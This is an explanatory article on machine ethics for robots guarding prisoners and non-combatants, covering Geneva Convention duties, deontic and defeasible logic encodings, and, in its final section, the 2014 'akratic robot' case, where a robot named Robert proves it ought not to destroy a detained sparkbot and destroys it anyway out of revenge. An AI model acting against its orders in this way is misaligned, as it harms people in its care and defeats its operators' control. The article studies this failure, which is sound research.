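# Machine ethics for robots that deal with detainees and non-combatants

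## Who may not be harmed, and what is owed to people in custody

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral and legal limits into the behaviour of machines. One branch concerns robots that deal with people who are no longer fighting or never were, such as soldiers who have surrendered, the wounded, civilians in a combat zone, and inmates of a camp or prison. Researchers in this branch use formal logic, sensors and control software to implement duties toward these people that the law of armed conflict and international prison standards already set out, often in great detail.

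Soldiers have already surrendered to armed ground robots. Suppose one drops his rifle and raises his hands, and the robot keeps its gun on him while he walks towards the lines of the force that sent it. A person may be making each decision to use force by remote control, or the robot may be autonomous, selecting and carrying out the action itself after someone has activated it. Either way, the soldier is in the power of the people who use the robot. They must not shoot him. They also owe him water, a way out of the shelling, and a medic if he is bleeding, but the robot may be unable to provide any of these.

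A detainee is anyone whom an authority holds in custody. Detainees are in that authority's power and depend on it for safety, food and care. A prisoner of war is a detainee with a special status under the Third Geneva Convention.

### The protected groups

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols form the core of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. In the broad sense used here, a non-combatant is anyone a fighter may not attack, though legal texts often use the word more narrowly. This includes civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities, medical and religious personnel, and people who are hors de combat ("out of the fight").

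Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international conflicts, defines civilians as people who belong neither to the armed forces nor to the other fighting groups that qualify for prisoner-of-war status. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Article 50 also requires an attacker who cannot tell whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. This default suits a machine whose camera provides only probabilities, although the article sets no threshold below which doubt can be ignored.

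The First Geneva Convention, or *Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949), protects army chaplains and medical staff whose only work is to search for, collect, transport or treat the wounded and sick, or to prevent disease. Soldiers with some training as stretcher-bearers or orderlies have the same protection only while they are doing that work. A medical unit keeps its protection even if its staff carry arms and use them to defend themselves or their patients, so a robot that treated everyone with a visible rifle as a lawful target would sometimes target a medic.

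Article 41 of Additional Protocol I gives three ways of being hors de combat:

- the person is in the power of an adverse party;
- the person clearly expresses an intention to surrender;
- wounds or sickness have left the person unconscious or otherwise incapable of self-defence.

In all three cases, the person must also abstain from any hostile act and not attempt to escape. A wounded man who keeps firing from the ground therefore has no protection under this article. The article bans attacks on anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. This seems to mean that a robot's users cannot excuse an attack by blaming a poor image classifier if the person's raised hands were visible.

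Michael Cottier explains, in a commentary reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service on international crimes, that soldiers who lay down their arms become prisoners of war only when they come into the enemy's power. Until then, the ban on attacking people hors de combat protects them. With a robot, this interval could be long, because the nearest human captor may be several kilometres away. Once the soldiers are in the enemy's power, the Third Geneva Convention protects them until their final release and return home. If there is doubt about whether a captured fighter qualifies as a prisoner of war, the fighter keeps this protection until a competent tribunal has decided.

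### Refraining and providing

Some of the duties owed to detainees and non-combatants are duties to refrain, such as not killing or humiliating them. Others are duties to provide, such as feeding them, treating their wounds and moving them out of danger. Common Article 3, which all four Geneva Conventions share, consists mostly of duties to refrain. It sets minimum rules for each side in a conflict within a single country, and it protects everyone who takes no active part in the hostilities, including fighters who have laid down their arms. It prohibits murder, mutilation, cruel treatment, torture, hostage-taking, humiliating or degrading treatment, and sentences or executions without a judgment from a regular court. It also requires each side to collect the wounded and sick and care for them.

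Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention requires captors to treat prisoners humanely at all times and to protect them from violence, intimidation, insults and public curiosity. The protection from public curiosity is relevant to any robot that films whatever is in front of it. Under Article 17, a prisoner is required to give only his name, rank, date of birth and serial number. Interrogators may not use torture or any other coercion to learn more, nor may they threaten, insult or disadvantage a prisoner who refuses to answer. A robot that questioned a prisoner while pointing a gun at him would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

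Under Article 42, using weapons against prisoners of war, especially those who are escaping, is "an extreme measure", and guards must always first give warnings appropriate to the circumstances. This rule matters because a prisoner who runs falls outside the definition of hors de combat in Article 41 of the Protocol. He is still a prisoner of war, so his guards must still warn him and treat shooting as exceptional. Applying this to a robot raises further difficulties, which belong with the rules on attack, escape and self-defence.

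The captor's duty to provide for prisoners begins at capture. Article 19 requires captors to evacuate prisoners as soon as possible to camps far enough from the fighting to be out of danger, and not to expose them needlessly while they wait. Prisoners may be kept temporarily in a danger zone only if their wounds or sickness would make the journey riskier than staying. During the evacuation the captor must give them food, drinking water, clothing and medical attention, and must list their identities. In the camp the detaining state pays for their upkeep and medical care. Rations must keep them in good health and prevent weight loss, and they must have a medical inspection at least once a month that includes being weighed. If unusual conditions of combat make evacuation impossible, Article 41 of the Protocol requires the captor to release the prisoners and take all feasible precautions for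 their safety. That provision could well apply to a small robot that has accepted a surrender and has no troops near enough to collect the prisoner.

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention requires a party to care for the wounded in its power without adverse distinction on grounds such as sex, race, nationality, religion or political opinion. Only urgent medical reasons may determine the order of treatment, so an enemy with a severed artery is treated before a friendly soldier with a broken wrist. Article 15 adds a duty to search for and collect the wounded without delay, at all times and particularly after an engagement.

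Prohibitions and duties to provide require different things of a machine. A robot can comply with every prohibition in these texts by standing still with its weapon switched off. But if it guards a prisoner this way for several days and nobody else attends to him, he may die of thirst. Under Article 13, an unlawful act or omission that causes a prisoner's death is a serious breach. Duties to provide also compete with one another for resources, which prohibitions do not. A guard can refrain from torturing forty prisoners as easily as one, but there may not be enough water or stretchers for all forty, and somebody then needs a rule of priority like the medical one in Article 12.

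### Custody in war and custody in prison

Courts imprison convicts for something they did, whereas captors hold prisoners of war, who need not have done anything wrong, to keep them out of the fighting. Hackett and Comninos, who work on detention at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describe this captivity as non-punitive deprivation of liberty, with extensive freedom of movement inside the camp. Apart from penal and disciplinary sanctions, close confinement is lawful only where a prisoner's health makes it necessary. Hackett and Comninos warn that software built for a high-security prison can go wrong in a camp because it carries over the assumptions of a harsher regime.

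The main international standard for prisons is the United Nations Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners, known as the Nelson Mandela Rules. Under Rule 82, staff may use force against prisoners only in self-defence, in cases of attempted escape, or against active or passive physical resistance to a lawful order. They may use no more force than is strictly necessary and must report the incident to the prison director immediately. Staff in direct contact with prisoners should not normally carry arms. The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT) interprets the rule to mean that force remains a last resort even when one of the three grounds applies.

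A second text, the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), addresses police and other law enforcement officials, including soldiers where the military exercises police powers. Principle 15 allows force against people in custody only when it is strictly necessary for security and order in the institution, or when someone's personal safety is threatened. Principle 16 sets a tighter rule for firearms, which officials may use only to defend themselves or others against an immediate threat of death or serious injury, or when strictly necessary to stop the escape of a detainee who presents a grave danger to life. The principles permit intentional lethal fire only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

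The two regimes differ most on escape. Suppose an unarmed thief climbs a prison wall. Rule 82 lets the staff pull him down, but Principle 16 forbids them to shoot him, because he threatens nobody's life. Under Article 42 of the Third Geneva Convention, on its wording, whether guards may shoot an escaping prisoner of war depends on whether they warned him and whether the case is extreme, not on how dangerous he is. The texts also differ in legal weight. The Conventions are treaties that bind the states party to them, while the United Nations drew up the Basic Principles to assist governments, which should respect them within their own national law. A robot guard would need to know which regime applied before it could determine what force was allowed.

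### Whether custody strengthens the duty

Hackett and Comninos write that the lives of people detained by a warring party depend entirely on their captors' decisions. Detainees are cut off from family and community, which leaves them open to ill-treatment, disappearance and neglect. The moral argument for a stronger duty starts from this dependence. Before capture, a soldier's ability to fight gave his enemies a reason to attack him, and capture removes that reason. The captor also takes away his rifle, his freedom to take cover, and his chance of finding water or walking to a field hospital. Because the captor has taken away the soldier's means of looking after himself, the captor acquires a duty to look after him. Rule 3 of *The Nelson Mandela Rules* applies similar reasoning to convicts, stating that loss of liberty is an affliction in itself because it takes away self-determination, so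 the prison must not add to the suffering.

A sceptic can reply that none of this requires a special duty. Nobody may kill or torture a harmless person. A disarmed prisoner is harmless and the exception for fighting no longer applies, so his captor owes him only what everyone owes everyone. This looks right, or nearly right, for duties to refrain from harm. Common Article 3 gives the same protection, in the same sentence, to a captured fighter and to a farmer who has never held a gun. Even the duty to provide food and water can fit the sceptic's account, since locking a man up without them is a way of killing him.

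The account has difficulty explaining why a captor must meet needs he did not create. Under the Third Convention, the detaining state has to pay for a prisoner's spectacles and dentures, protect him from a hostile crowd, and feed him enough to maintain his weight, even if his own army was starving him. A passer-by owes a stranger much less, if anything. The captor owes these things because the prisoner cannot get them from anyone else. Dependence on a captor cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the duty to search for the wounded applies before anybody holds them. The duties also do not rest on a bargain in which the prisoner surrenders in exchange for decent treatment, because an unconscious man has agreed to nothing, and under Article 7 prisoners of war cannot renounce their rights.

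Custody gives the captor new duties to provide for the detainee and leaves fewer excuses for force, since someone who has disarmed a man can seldom claim to fear him. It probably does not make killing a harmless person any more wrong. If custody brings duties of its own, a robot needs more than a single rule against harming people who pose no threat, because the robot or the people running it must also keep track of whether they are holding someone, how long they have held him, and when he last had water.

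### Duties of people, rules for machines

These duties fall on states and people, not on the robot. Under Article 12 of the Third Geneva Convention, prisoners are in the hands of the enemy state, not of the individuals or units that captured them, and the state is responsible for their treatment even if individuals are responsible too. Article 39 puts every camp under the immediate authority of a commissioned officer, who must have a copy of the Convention and make sure that the guards know its provisions. Hackett and Comninos give the ICRC's view that humans must make the legal determinations, because the law places its obligations on humans and on the states or armed groups they represent. They are writing about software that helps decide whom to intern and how to run a camp, but the reasoning also applies to an armed robot.

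A rule in a robot's software is therefore a way for people to carry out their own duties, like a standing order or a duty roster. The state has failed a prisoner who goes without water, even if the software runs exactly as its programmers intended.

Anyone writing such a rule has to distinguish the law's obligations, prohibitions and permissions. For example, an agent must evacuate prisoners from the combat zone, must not coerce them for information, and may keep them inside a camp's perimeter. Prohibiting an act means obliging the agent not to do it, and an act is permissible when no prohibition covers it. A likely mistake is to treat a permission as an obligation. Article 42 permits shooting at an escaping prisoner in an extreme case but never requires it. Software that treated this permission as an obligation would fire at every escaping prisoner who ignored a warning.

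The texts also differ in how easily a machine could check compliance. A computer can verify that a monthly weighing took place, but "humanely" in Article 13 and "appropriate to the circumstances" in Article 42 have no numerical measure, so a person has to decide what they mean in a given setting before a robot can apply them.

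## Writing the duty not to harm a prisoner in formal logic

Once people have decided what a rule means, someone has to write it in a form a computer can apply. One option is formal logic, a language with a fixed grammar and fixed rules for deriving one statement from others. A deontic logic has symbols for obligation, prohibition and permission.

### Acting only on proof

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. Human overseers first choose an ethical code and state it in English. For a robot used in war, the code would have to forbid harming non-combatants, except perhaps in very special cases. Engineers then translate the code into formulas and add others for general truths, such as the order of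 moments in time, and for the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan of a hospital. Before each meaningful action, the robot needs a proof from these formulas that the action is permissible. It must also do whatever the code makes obligatory, subject to ties and conflicts. If the automated reasoning gives no verdict, the robot stops and consults its overseers.

The authors prefer proof to testing because a robot can pass every trial and still fail the next one, whereas a proof covers every case that fits its premises. But some of those premises describe the scene, and a proof that a man is a lawful target is worthless if the robot has mistaken his crutch for a rifle. Stopping to consult an officer can also harm detainees, who may go without water while the robot waits for an answer.

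Their demonstration takes place in an imagined intensive-care unit. One robot looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. A second robot looks after a patient in extreme pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. There are four candidate codes:

- a harsh code, under which the first robot ought to end the life support;
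- an extended harsh code, which adds that the second robot ought to delay the painkiller;
- a benevolent code, under which the second robot ought not to delay the painkiller;
- an extended benevolent code, which adds that the first robot ought not to end the life support.

The researchers ranked the four possible outcomes by hand and found that only the extended benevolent code guaranteed the best one, in which both patients get proper care. The proof assumes that the robots carry out their stringent obligations. The shorter benevolent code fails because it contains nothing about life support, so nobody can prove from it that the first patient survives. In a case with two robots and two actions, automated reasoning can show which code guarantees the result people want, but people still have to supply the codes and the ranking.

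### The operators of deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds one operator, O, to ordinary logic. Op means that p ought to be the case. With ¬ for "not", the same operator also expresses prohibition and permission:

- p is obligatory: Op
- p is forbidden: O¬p
- p is permissible: ¬O¬p

If h stands for "the robot hits the prisoner", the prohibition on hitting him is O¬h. Besides the ordinary laws of logic, and a rule that makes every provable statement obligatory, the system has two axioms:

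- A2: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- A3: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

These formulas do not specify who has a duty or when it applies. O¬h means only that it ought to be the case that the robot does not hit the prisoner. The hospital demonstration therefore used a richer logic that can express that a particular robot ought to see to it that something happens.

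### An obligation with an agent, a condition and a time

Bringsjord's laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute later developed the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), which combines obligation with belief, knowledge, desire, intention and time. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, print its grammar, in which an obligation has this form:

O(a, t, φ, happens(action(a\*, α), t′))

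- a is the agent that has the obligation.
- t is the time at which the agent has it.
- φ is the condition under which it applies.
- α is a type of action, such as giving water.
- a\* is the agent as it refers to itself. A robot could have a rule for "guard robot 3" on file without having the information that it is guard robot 3.
- action(a\*, α) is the agent's own performance of that action.
- happens(…, t′) places the performance at time t′.

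The whole formula means that at time t, if φ holds, agent a is obligated to do α at t′. A separate rule of inference connects obligation to conduct. If the agent believes φ, believes that it has the obligation, and does have it, then it knows that it intends to act. "Believes" names an operator in the logic and does not imply an inner life. The rule makes conduct depend on perception, because a robot that does not recognize a man as a prisoner cannot use this rule to form an intention to spare him.

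Suppose a guard robot g works at a collection point, where troops gather prisoners before evacuating them. A first attempt at "do not harm a person in your custody" might be the following, for every person p and all times t and t′ with t no later than t′:

O(g, t, holds(custody(p), t′), happens(action(g\*, refrain(harm(p))), t′))

The word "refrain" is needed because, in the grammar as printed, the last slot takes an action that happens and has no room for "not". The engineer also has to define it:

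happens(action(g, refrain(α)), t) → ¬happens(action(g, α), t)

Without this definition, "refrain" has no meaning in the logic, so a theorem prover would find no conflict between refraining from harming a man and harming him.

Even with the definition, the rule is too narrow. It covers only the robot's own actions, so a robot that stands by while one prisoner beats another still complies, although Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention requires captors to protect prisoners from violence. Bringsjord and colleagues give a broader pattern when they formalise Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being. In their version, for every robot, every human and every state of affairs that injures that human, the robot ought to see to it that the state of affairs does not come about. This covers the beating, but it is too broad, because it makes the guard robot responsible for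 preventing every injury to anyone anywhere. A workable rule has to limit which people the robot must protect and from which dangers.

### The injured prisoner

Both encodings assume that nobody has broken a rule yet. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of their method and illustrate it with a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Their version concerns a surgeon, but the paradox works equally well with a prisoner. Let i mean "the robot injures the prisoner" and m mean "the robot calls a medic". The medic has to cross a shelled road to reach the collection point, so nobody should call her for an unhurt prisoner.

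1. O¬i. The robot ought not to injure him.
2. O(¬i → ¬m). It ought to be that if the robot does not injure him, it does not call a medic.
3. i → Om. If the robot injures him, it ought to call a medic.
4. i. The robot has injured him.

All four statements can plainly be true together. Standard deontic logic nevertheless derives a contradiction from them:

5. O¬i → O¬m, from line 2 by axiom A2.
6. O¬m, from lines 1 and 5.
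7. Om, from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬m, from line 7 by axiom A3.
9. O¬m and ¬O¬m, from lines 6 and 8.

A contradiction is dangerous for a robot that acts on proofs, because in classical logic everything follows from it. Once the robot has injured the prisoner, its theorem prover could prove both that calling the medic is permissible and that shooting the prisoner is.

Rewriting the conditionals so that they share one form does not help, because one of the rules then becomes redundant. If the rule against needless calls is written ¬i → O¬m, it follows from the fact that the robot has injured the man, since in classical logic a conditional with a false first part is automatically true. If the duty to call a medic is written O(i → m), it follows from the ban on injuring him. So does O(i → ¬m), under which an injured man ought *not* to get a medic.

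The usual remedy is a conditional obligation, written O(m | i) and read "given i, m is obligatory". The guard's rules then become O¬i, O(¬m | ¬i) and O(m | i). Because the robot has injured the prisoner, only the last rule's condition is met, and the robot ought to call a medic. The ban on injuring him still applies, so the injury still counts as a violation. The duty to call a medic is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which means it arises because the robot has broken another duty. A 2014 example about a detainee and a robot named Robert concerns this kind of case.

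This remedy drops the inference in line 5, which derived a further duty from what ought to be the case even though the first duty had already failed. DCEC has a slot for the condition, φ, and none of the fifteen rules that Bringsjord and Giancola list plays the role for obligation that A2 plays in the standard system. The contradiction therefore cannot arise in the same way.

### Water before a deadline

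Suppose every prisoner must have water by a time d. The obvious encoding states that there is some moment t′ before d at which the robot ought to give him water. This is wrong, because it selects one particular moment, and a robot that brought the water ten minutes earlier would not have done what the formula requires. The duty is to give him water at some moment or other before d. DCEC can express something close to this by moving the deadline into the condition. Let ℓ be the last moment at which the robot can still deliver the water in time:

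O(g, t, holds(custody(p), ℓ) ∧ ¬holds(watered(p), ℓ), happens(action(g\*, giveWater(p)), ℓ))

In words, if p is in custody and has still had no water at ℓ, the robot must give him some then. If a soldier has already given him water, the condition is false and the robot does not have to act. The engineer also has to specify that drinking makes "watered" true and that "watered" becomes false again after some number of hours. The Third Geneva Convention requires sufficient drinking water but gives no figure, so a person has to choose the number of hours.

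There is a simpler notation for deadlines in SLEEC rules, whose name stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) sets out a version with IF, THEN and UNLESS, and with WITHIN a period OTHERWISE a fallback. A rule for the collection point could be:

IF a prisoner arrives THEN give him water WITHIN 30 minutes OTHERWISE alert the duty officer, UNLESS he has an abdominal wound IN WHICH CASE call a medic

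The OTHERWISE clause is itself a contrary-to-duty obligation, since it takes effect only once the robot has missed the deadline.

A list of prohibited actions cannot replace a rule that requires the robot to act, because an idle robot complies with the whole list while the prisoner goes without water. Software that only checks proposed actions has the same limitation. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, for example, compares a proposed lethal action with stored constraint records. If the robot loses track of a prisoner and proposes no action, the governor has nothing to check.

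In standard deontic logic, the prohibition "do not fail to give him water" is equivalent to an obligation to give him water, so including it in the list would add a duty to provide. Forbidding *states* is more useful. *Think and Do the Right Thing* (Scheutz and Malle, 2014) describes an extension of the robot software DIARC that accepts goal states and impermissible states as well as actions. Its example is "keep the patient hydrated", which is easier to write than all the ways of doing it. A robot that did nothing while a prisoner became dehydrated would violate a ban on the state "prisoner dehydrated". But while checking whether an action is on a list is quick, working out whether a state implies a forbidden one takes formal reasoning that may never finish, and Scheutz and Malle did not yet know how best to limit it.

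### Exceptions

Most rules about prisoners have exceptions. Captors must evacuate prisoners from a danger zone, for instance, but need not move a wounded prisoner if the journey would be riskier for him than staying. In classical logic, "evacuate every prisoner" and "you need not evacuate this one" contradict each other. An engineer could write the exception into the main rule, but then the robot would have to prove that the journey is not riskier before it moved anyone, and each new exception would require rewriting the rule.

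Defeasible logic handles this differently. A defeasible rule gives its conclusion unless a stronger rule defeats it. With ⇒O for "normally obligatory" and ⇒P for "normally permitted", the evacuation rule becomes:

- r1: prisoner(p) ⇒O evacuate(p)
- r2: prisoner(p), journeyRiskier(p) ⇒P ¬evacuate(p)
- r2 > r1, meaning that r2 prevails where both apply

By default the robot evacuates the man, and it may leave him only if it has evidence that moving him is riskier. If its sensors miss internal bleeding, it moves someone who should have stayed. The opposite default would leave healthy men under shellfire whenever the evidence was weak. The notation can express either default, so a person has to decide which mistake is worse.

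*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) measured how such rules perform when a robot has to learn the facts from a camera. A simulated arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells. One rule banned the cube from the centre cell, but a stronger rule permitted entry when there was a green sign. Another rule required the cube to leave the centre if it had entered unlawfully, which is a contrary-to-duty obligation like calling the medic. The researchers ran each version of the robot 400 times.

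A robot arm that discarded any plan it predicted to be unlawful complied with the law in 64.7% of runs, against about 11% for an arm without this legal layer. With perfect information about the cube's position, compliance under the same rules was 93%, so most of the failures came from perception and prediction. Adding a four-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%. The legal check took about 17 milliseconds, so speed was not the obstacle, at least with so few rules.

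The errors also led the software to infer duties that did not exist. It inferred 129 times that the cube had to leave the centre, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not at the centre. At this error rate, more than half of a guard robot's calls to the medic would be for prisoners it had not hurt. The problem is probably worse with prisoners than in the experiment, because an injury under a coat is much harder to locate than a cube on a grid.

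A single rule also had several reasonable readings. "Stay out of the centre cell" can apply to the cube's centre or the whole cube, and to its entire path or only its final position. Scoring the same runs under different readings changed measured compliance by as much as 32 percentage points. "Do not enter the prisoners' tent" is ambiguous in the same way for a robot with a long arm, which could reach inside while its body stays outside.

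### When two duties conflict

A ranking such as r2 > r1 settles a conflict only if somebody foresaw it. Otherwise the robot may face a dilemma, which Scheutz and Malle define with three formulas:

- OA: the agent ought to do A.
- OB: the agent ought to do B.
- ¬◇(A ∧ B): doing both is physically impossible.

Suppose the guard robot is alone with forty prisoners and the water tank is 300 metres away. It ought to stay because a hostile crowd is nearby (OA), and it ought to fetch water (OB), but it cannot do both. Together, OA and OB imply O(A ∧ B), an obligation to do both. If the engineer has also included the principle that "ought" implies "can", it follows that the robot can do both, which contradicts the premise that it cannot. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) uses variations on the trolley problem to construct cases in which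 an autonomous device provably cannot meet the standards set for it, so better programming will not remove every such conflict.

Scheutz and Malle give the example of a care robot that must ask a remote supervisor before giving any medication. Its patient is in agony and the wireless link is down. They point out that, under the principle "ought implies can", the robot has no duty to obtain permission because it cannot obtain it, so it may give the painkiller and justify itself later. This seems reasonable for a harmless pill in someone's home. It would be a bad rule for an armed robot on a battlefield, where the enemy jams radio links, because the robot would lose its duty to consult an officer each time the link failed. The 2006 method would make the robot stop instead, which is safer when it is deciding whether to shoot but worse when it is deciding whether to bring water. A designer could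 reasonably use different defaults for force and for care.

### Confinement as a harm

All these encodings use a predicate such as harm(p) without defining it. Harm is difficult to define for a robot guard because locking people in, tying their wrists and searching them are all ordinarily harms, so a robot with a strict ban on harm could not guard anyone.

Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, discuss the same difficulty in health care. A surgical robot has to cut the patient, so it must treat the incision as acceptable and a nicked artery as unacceptable. They describe the incision in two ways, first as an acceptable harm and then as not a harm at all. In logic these are different designs. If confinement is not a harm, the engineer removes it from the definition and no rule restricts it. If it is a harm that the law permits under conditions, the engineer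 keeps a general prohibition and adds a permission that defeats it:

- r3: person(p) ⇒O ¬confine(p)
- r4: lawfullyHeld(p) ⇒P confine(p)
- r4 > r3

The second design is better for custody. When the ground for holding a prisoner ends, for example because the war is over, lawfullyHeld(p) becomes false and the prohibition applies again without any new instruction. This design also fits the principle in the Nelson Mandela Rules that loss of liberty is an affliction in itself. The surgical comparison is limited because a patient normally consents to the incision and expects to benefit from it, while a prisoner has usually done neither. The permission to confine him therefore has to come from law and should extend no further than the law does, so permission to keep him inside the camp perimeter does not include permission to put him in a cell.

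Hutler and colleagues also propose a "sphere of responsibility", which would limit the harms a robot is responsible for according to its task and abilities. This scope falls between the narrow rule about the robot's own actions and the very wide one adapted from Asimov. Within the sphere, some omissions count as causing harm. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge in the wound has caused the infection, because removing the sponge was part of a task it had begun. By the same reasoning, a robot assigned to supply prisoners causes harm if it leaves them without water.

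To identify harms in practice, one researcher is building a "harm ontology", a map that connects features of objects with the vulnerabilities of particular people. An object counts as dangerous only in relation to someone. For example, cable ties that are safe on most prisoners could injure a man with a broken wrist. The map is also meant to include harms to dignity, which in a camp would include filming a prisoner for public display.

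Restraints can be slightly or dangerously tight, and a predicate that is simply true or false cannot represent the difference. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) argues that two-valued logic is too coarse for ethical judgement, and extends SLEEC rules with fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be partly true. This helps a robot compare a tight restraint with a tighter one, but the robot must still either loosen the restraint or leave it, so someone has to decide how tight it can be before the robot loosens it.

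### How much of the law is machine-readable

Work on encoding IHL has concentrated on attack. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022), wrote three tests from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I as formulas. Their proportionality test divides the expected incidental harm to civilians, IH, by the expected military advantage, MA, and treats an attack as lawful if the result does not exceed a threshold p:

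IH / MA ≤ p

The formula is clear, but the law gives no value for p and no unit for measuring either quantity. The authors suggest training a model on people's ratings of possible outcomes. Their formula for choosing between targets mistranslates Article 57, which requires an attacker who can choose between targets of similar military value to take the one that endangers civilians least. As printed, the formula selects the first target if the values are similar and the first endangers civilians less, and otherwise selects the second. It therefore selects the second target whenever the values differ, whatever the danger to civilians, which the article does not require. The work is a position paper about a hypothetical system.

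More recent projects cover other parts of the subject, and most do not translate the law into formal logic. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) converts targeting norms into metrics for scoring the military decisions of language models. These metrics measure conduct but do not constrain it. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives a language model ten rules of engagement for a checkpoint, each with an identifier and a priority. One rule limits the system to observing and reporting if it suspects that non-combatants are present. This is cautious about force, but it would also stop the system from helping a wounded civilian.

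*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes "smart legal instruments", which are legal texts tied to an AI system and evaluated by software each time the system acts. The paper includes military mission plans among the possible instruments but leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Waldner and colleagues tested rules that were invented for a grid and a cube.

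In a June 2026 talk, *Risks to IHL Compliance*, Kwik (2026) still listed translating IHL into concrete specifications as a problem, because the norms are abstract and many of the people involved lack legal expertise. The Article 57 formulas and the ten checkpoint rules contain nothing about accepting a surrender, evacuating prisoners or giving them water. A developer who started from either would have to write all the rules of custody, including how many hours a prisoner may go without water.

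## A robot that harms its prisoner: the 2014 detainee example

A developer who had written all the rules of custody would still have to install them on a robot that runs other software. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014) describe a robot that has the right rule about its prisoner, correctly infers what the rule requires, and destroys the prisoner anyway. They attribute this to two pieces of software that cause no trouble separately.

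### Robert and the sparkbot

Robert is a Nao, a humanoid robot made by Aldebaran Robotics. In the story it starts as a rescue robot, and its makers give it a self-defence module so that it can protect itself in the field. Later its handlers also want it to capture and manage detainees. They cheerfully install a second module for that job because someone has "shown" (the paper's quotation marks) that it is free of problems.

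The enemy uses sparkbots, robots that can knock a Nao over by driving into it. Sparkbots have toppled and damaged Robert before. In the example, this is assumed to have left Robert with a lasting desire to destroy any sparkbot it can. The suggested scale for the strength of such a desire runs from 1 (slight) to 5 (irresistible).

Robert then receives an order to detain and hold any sparkbot it meets. It meets one, immobilises it and holds it. The story has two versions from here:

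- In Sequence 1, the desire for revenge takes hold. Robert proves that it ought not to destroy its prisoner, and then destroys it.
- In Sequence 2, Robert resists the desire, because ethical-reasoning software connected to its operating system controls what it does.

The researchers demonstrated the case with two real robots. Bringsjord and Giancola reproduced the story and its definitions in their 2019 lecture slides.

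### The eight conditions of akrasia

Akrasia, or weakness of will, means acting against what one judges one ought to do. The abstract of the 2014 paper gives the example of Jones, who knows he ought not to drink until he passes out, earnestly wants not to, and still orders highball after highball with his friends. Bringsjord and colleagues hold that only persons can suffer from akrasia in the full sense, and that robots cannot be persons because they have no subjective awareness. A poorly engineered robot could still have a purely "intellectual" version (John Pollock's term), in which akrasia is only a pattern of formulas in a logic.

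Their definition, which they call Augustinian, has eight conditions. In Robert's case, the forbidden action is destroying the sparkbot in revenge, and the obligatory action is continuing to detain it without harming it.

1. The agent believes that it ought to do the obligatory action. Robert has its order, and proves that it ought not to destroy the prisoner.
2. The agent desires to do the forbidden action. Robert has wanted to destroy sparkbots since they knocked it over.
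3. Doing the forbidden action rules out doing the obligatory one. Robert cannot keep holding an unharmed sparkbot that it has destroyed.
4. The agent knows this. The story takes Robert's knowledge for granted.
5. When the agent acts, its desire overrides its belief about what it ought to do. This is the moment when revenge gets the better of Robert.
6. The agent does the forbidden action. Robert destroys the sparkbot.
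7. The action results from the desire. Robert destroys the sparkbot for revenge, and not because anyone ordered it to.
8. Afterwards, the agent believes that it ought to have done the obligatory action. Bringsjord and Giancola label this "regret". The story ends with the destruction and includes no such moment.

The authors call the condition about overriding "humbling". They write that a surge of raw emotion usually accompanies the moment of defeat in people, and they despair of capturing it in mathematics. Their formal version replaces the emotion with a mechanical condition that the robot intends the forbidden action and does not intend the obligatory one.

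They also need a formal meaning for "results from the desire", and they use two tests. Write Γ for the robot's premises, ⊢ for "proves" and ⊬ for "does not prove":

- Γ with the desire ⊢ the robot does the forbidden action
- Γ without the desire ⊬ the robot does the forbidden action

This resembles the "but for" test in law and shares a familiar weakness with it. If the self-defence module would have destroyed the sparkbot anyway, the second test fails, so the act is not akratic under the definition, even though the prisoner ends up in the same state.

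Regret is easier to formalise than it sounds, because a robot satisfies the condition if it keeps its original belief about its duty and applies that belief to the past. Thero (2024), writing about akrasia in people, mentions regret only as a condition that one might add to the definition.

### How two harmless modules produce a forbidden act

Under the formal definition, a robot can be akratic even if none of its modules is. The eight conditions have to follow from the combined knowledge bases of its operating system and all its modules. The combination can therefore have a fault even when inspectors have found nothing wrong with any part.

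A simplified example shows how. The formulas below are an illustration in standard deontic logic and are not the ones in the 2014 paper. Suppose the self-defence module contains one rule:

- near(x) ∧ attacked(x) → O disable(x). If a machine that has attacked Robert is within reach, Robert ought to disable it.

The detainee module contains two:

- detained(x) → near(x). A detainee is within Robert's reach.
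- detained(x) → O¬disable(x). Robert ought not to disable a detainee.

Now let s be a sparkbot that once knocked Robert over and that Robert has just captured.

1. attacked(s), from Robert's records.
2. detained(s), because Robert has carried out its order.
3. near(s), from line 2 and the detainee module.
4. O disable(s), from lines 1 and 3 and the self-defence module.
5. O¬disable(s), from line 2 and the detainee module.
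6. ¬O¬disable(s), from line 4, because nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

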